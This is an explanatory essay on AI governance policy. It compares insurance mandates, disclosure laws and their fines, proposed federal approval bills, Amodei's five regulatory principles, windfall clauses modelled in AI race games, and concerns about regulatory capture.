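
Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a $50 million safety measure would halve that chance. The measure saves $100 million a year in expected damages, but a fully insured company that pays a fixed premium gains nothing from it. If the insurer inspects the company and cuts its premium by $100 million for adopting the measure, buying it makes sense again. The discount would persuade even founders who wrongly think the risk is only 0.2%, and who would otherwise expect the measure to save just $10 million.

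Trout examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. He finds that safety has the most room to improve where accidents are catastrophic and hurt outsiders, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent such accidents and people tend to underestimate the risk. Frontier AI fits this description, and the race for market share adds to the problem.

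Insurers might not reduce the risk, however. In other industries, some have underpriced risks to win business or rewarded companies for filling in checklists, and policies typically exclude the kind of catastrophe that matters most here. Trout therefore thinks it would take a law to make insurance work. He would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, rather than impose a broad requirement to insure against everyday AI accidents. He would prefer them to use a single specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would then have a reason to watch the others, because one company's disaster would cost all of them money. He would also bar companies from using an insurer they alone own, because the risk would then stay with the company.

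Insurance would still cover only part of the danger, since Trout estimates that commercial insurers could pay about $20 billion. Critics also worry that lawmakers would treat insurance as a substitute for direct regulation. Trout's employer insures AI and could benefit from such a law, though he says it did not fund the research.

### Disclosure rules and the size of the fines

Most rules that already apply to frontier companies require them to test their models and report what they find. Tam's *United States* summarizes the state laws.

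| | Status | Main requirements | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test the most capable models; assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents; protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

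Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. A draft federal bill published in June would have allowed fines of $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

These sums look different next to the companies' sales. Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $7.7 million an hour:

| Fine | Amount | Share of the quarter's revenue | Time needed to earn it |
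|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.006% | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.02% | 23 minutes |
| June federal draft, one violation lasting all quarter | $92 million | 0.5% | 12 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of a year's revenue at this pace | $2 billion | 12% | 11 days |

The European figure is too high for now, because the law bases the fine on the previous year's revenue and Anthropic was much smaller in 2025. But only the European fine is large enough to affect when a company releases a model. If a month's delay costs $1 billion, no company will accept it to avoid a $1 million fine. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, which could cost much more than the fine.

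Small fines can still be enough to make a company publish a report, since writing one costs little compared with delaying a model. Disclosure also makes other penalties possible, because a state can sue a company whose public account of its safety work is false. Part of California's case against OpenAI is based on the company's public statements about safety.

But companies can comply without revealing much. Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. According to thezvi, this is evidence that a company may prepare one document for the law and another for real use. He supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a rule that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if they wanted to. In November, California published recommendations for going further, including safety standards and continuing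 oversight (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### Three bills that could stop a release

Requiring approval changes a company's incentives more than a small fine does. The two companies in Choi and colleagues' model would gain nothing by skipping tests if neither could sell an untested product. Senator Adam Schiff argued similarly for federal oversight in October, saying there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary rules to work, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

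*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Schiff's bill with two others before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
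| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Stage | Revision of a July bill | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards | Every advanced model needs approval first | Models must meet government standards |
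| Limits on speed | None | None | The regulator could set them |

The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit inputs to development, such as computing power. The regulator could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Act would make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders. Of the three bills, it comes closest to imposing a common speed limit, which in Gan's model reduced risk far more than audits did.

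Its main weakness is timing. The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, which is as long as the whole race in Gan's main scenario. Congress is also slow. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills a House committee had approved that summer had reached a vote of the full House. President Trump, whose signature a bill would normally need, has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

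### Amodei's five principles

On November 30 Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail:

- Companies must assess the risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or approved outside testers must examine and audit models, and officials can block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks are unacceptable.
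- Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
- Companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator can extend the wait.
- Each level of capability has matching safety and security standards, and the regulator can stop a model that does not meet them.

This goes further than what Amodei proposed in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted AI rules modeled on aircraft certification, with the power to block a model's deployment but not its training.

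The waiting period would slow automated research most. If people do most of the work and a new generation takes 12 months, a 90-day wait makes that 15 months, or 25% longer. If AI does nearly all the work and needs only one month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. In practice the delay would be smaller, because companies could continue their research with the previous model.

Some critics think this is still too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The evaluators may also see less than Amodei's plan implies. thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let some evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could require that access, but officials would still need enough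 expertise to understand what they saw.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a company's pledge to give away a large part of any profits that reach a noticeable share of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack add the pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race and find that it can also make companies more careful.

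Companies in that model have less reason to dread a rival's victory if the winner will give much of the prize to causes they value. If *e* is a company's enmity toward its rival, τ is the share of the prize pledged, and *d* measures how bad the company considers the donation, from 0 (as good as winning the money itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster), its enmity falls to

*e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

In the earlier example, the leader was 0.2 ahead and enmity was 0.5, which led to a 60% chance of disaster. If *d* is 0.2, the pledge has these effects:

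| Share of the prize pledged | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 60% |
| One-quarter | 0.39 | 49% |
| One-half | 0.28 | 28% |
| Two-thirds | 0.19 | 0% |

The two-thirds pledge also raises both companies' expected payoffs, from 0.4 to 0.87 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.70 for the follower, because they no longer risk losing everything in a disaster.

The result depends on companies valuing the donations. If *d* is 1, meaning they care nothing for the causes, enmity stays at 0.5 and the pledge has no effect. Winning is then worth less, but avoiding a disaster is too, so companies take the same risks as before.

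Reducing the reward for going first can make even selfish companies more careful, provided their losses from an accident don't shrink too. In Choi and colleagues' example, a company gained 0.144 by going first and lost 0.1 by releasing an untested product, so both companies released. If whichever company went first had to give away half of its extra profit, the gain would fall to 0.072, less than the loss. Neither company would then want to release first, though each might still release if it expected the other to.

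If only one company pledges to give up part of any extreme profits, its rivals can still keep all of theirs. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a pledge that takes effect only when every competitor has signed. They also acknowledge that a company with extreme profits might become powerful enough to ignore the courts. OpenAI's removal of its cap on investors' profits in 2025 suggests that investors may object much sooner. A tax on extreme profits would not need every company's consent, but neither the tax nor the pledge would affect the ordinary profits from releasing a model a month early.

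### Who influences the rules

Regulation can end up protecting the companies it is meant to control, a problem economists call regulatory capture. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video start-up, shares the worry that Amodei's plan would shut out newcomers, and says Amodei does not explain who would keep the regulator honest.

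Exempting small companies partly answers this objection. Anthropic's June proposal would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up would not have to pay for audits until it was large enough to afford them. But an exemption does not stop large companies from weakening the rules that apply to them.

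Anthropic's own lobbying has drawn this criticism. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. The principles Amodei published six weeks later are stricter, but the draft is a reason to judge the company by the bills it supports as well as by its essays.

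Others in the industry have campaigned for lighter rules. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

Technology companies have also asked Congress to override state AI laws. Their trade group CCIA estimates that this would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in force.

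States also face political and financial pressure. A Republican's AI safety bill in Utah passed a House committee without opposition but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, but it has a lot to lose if AI companies leave.

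Strine expects some small countries to offer AI companies protection from lawsuits in return for fees, much as tax havens offer protection from taxes. He wants courts to look through chains of subsidiaries until they reach an owner that can pay for the harm, and he wants rich democracies to agree on common rules.

How easily a company can escape a rule by moving depends on which activity triggers the rule. The EU AI Act covers any company that sells a model in the European Union, so a developer that moves its headquarters must still comply or lose its customers there. A limit on training or internal use is easier to avoid, because a company could do that work in a country without the limit and sell only the finished model in countries that have it. Those countries could ban models trained in breach of the limit, but they would need a way to find out how a foreign company had trained them.
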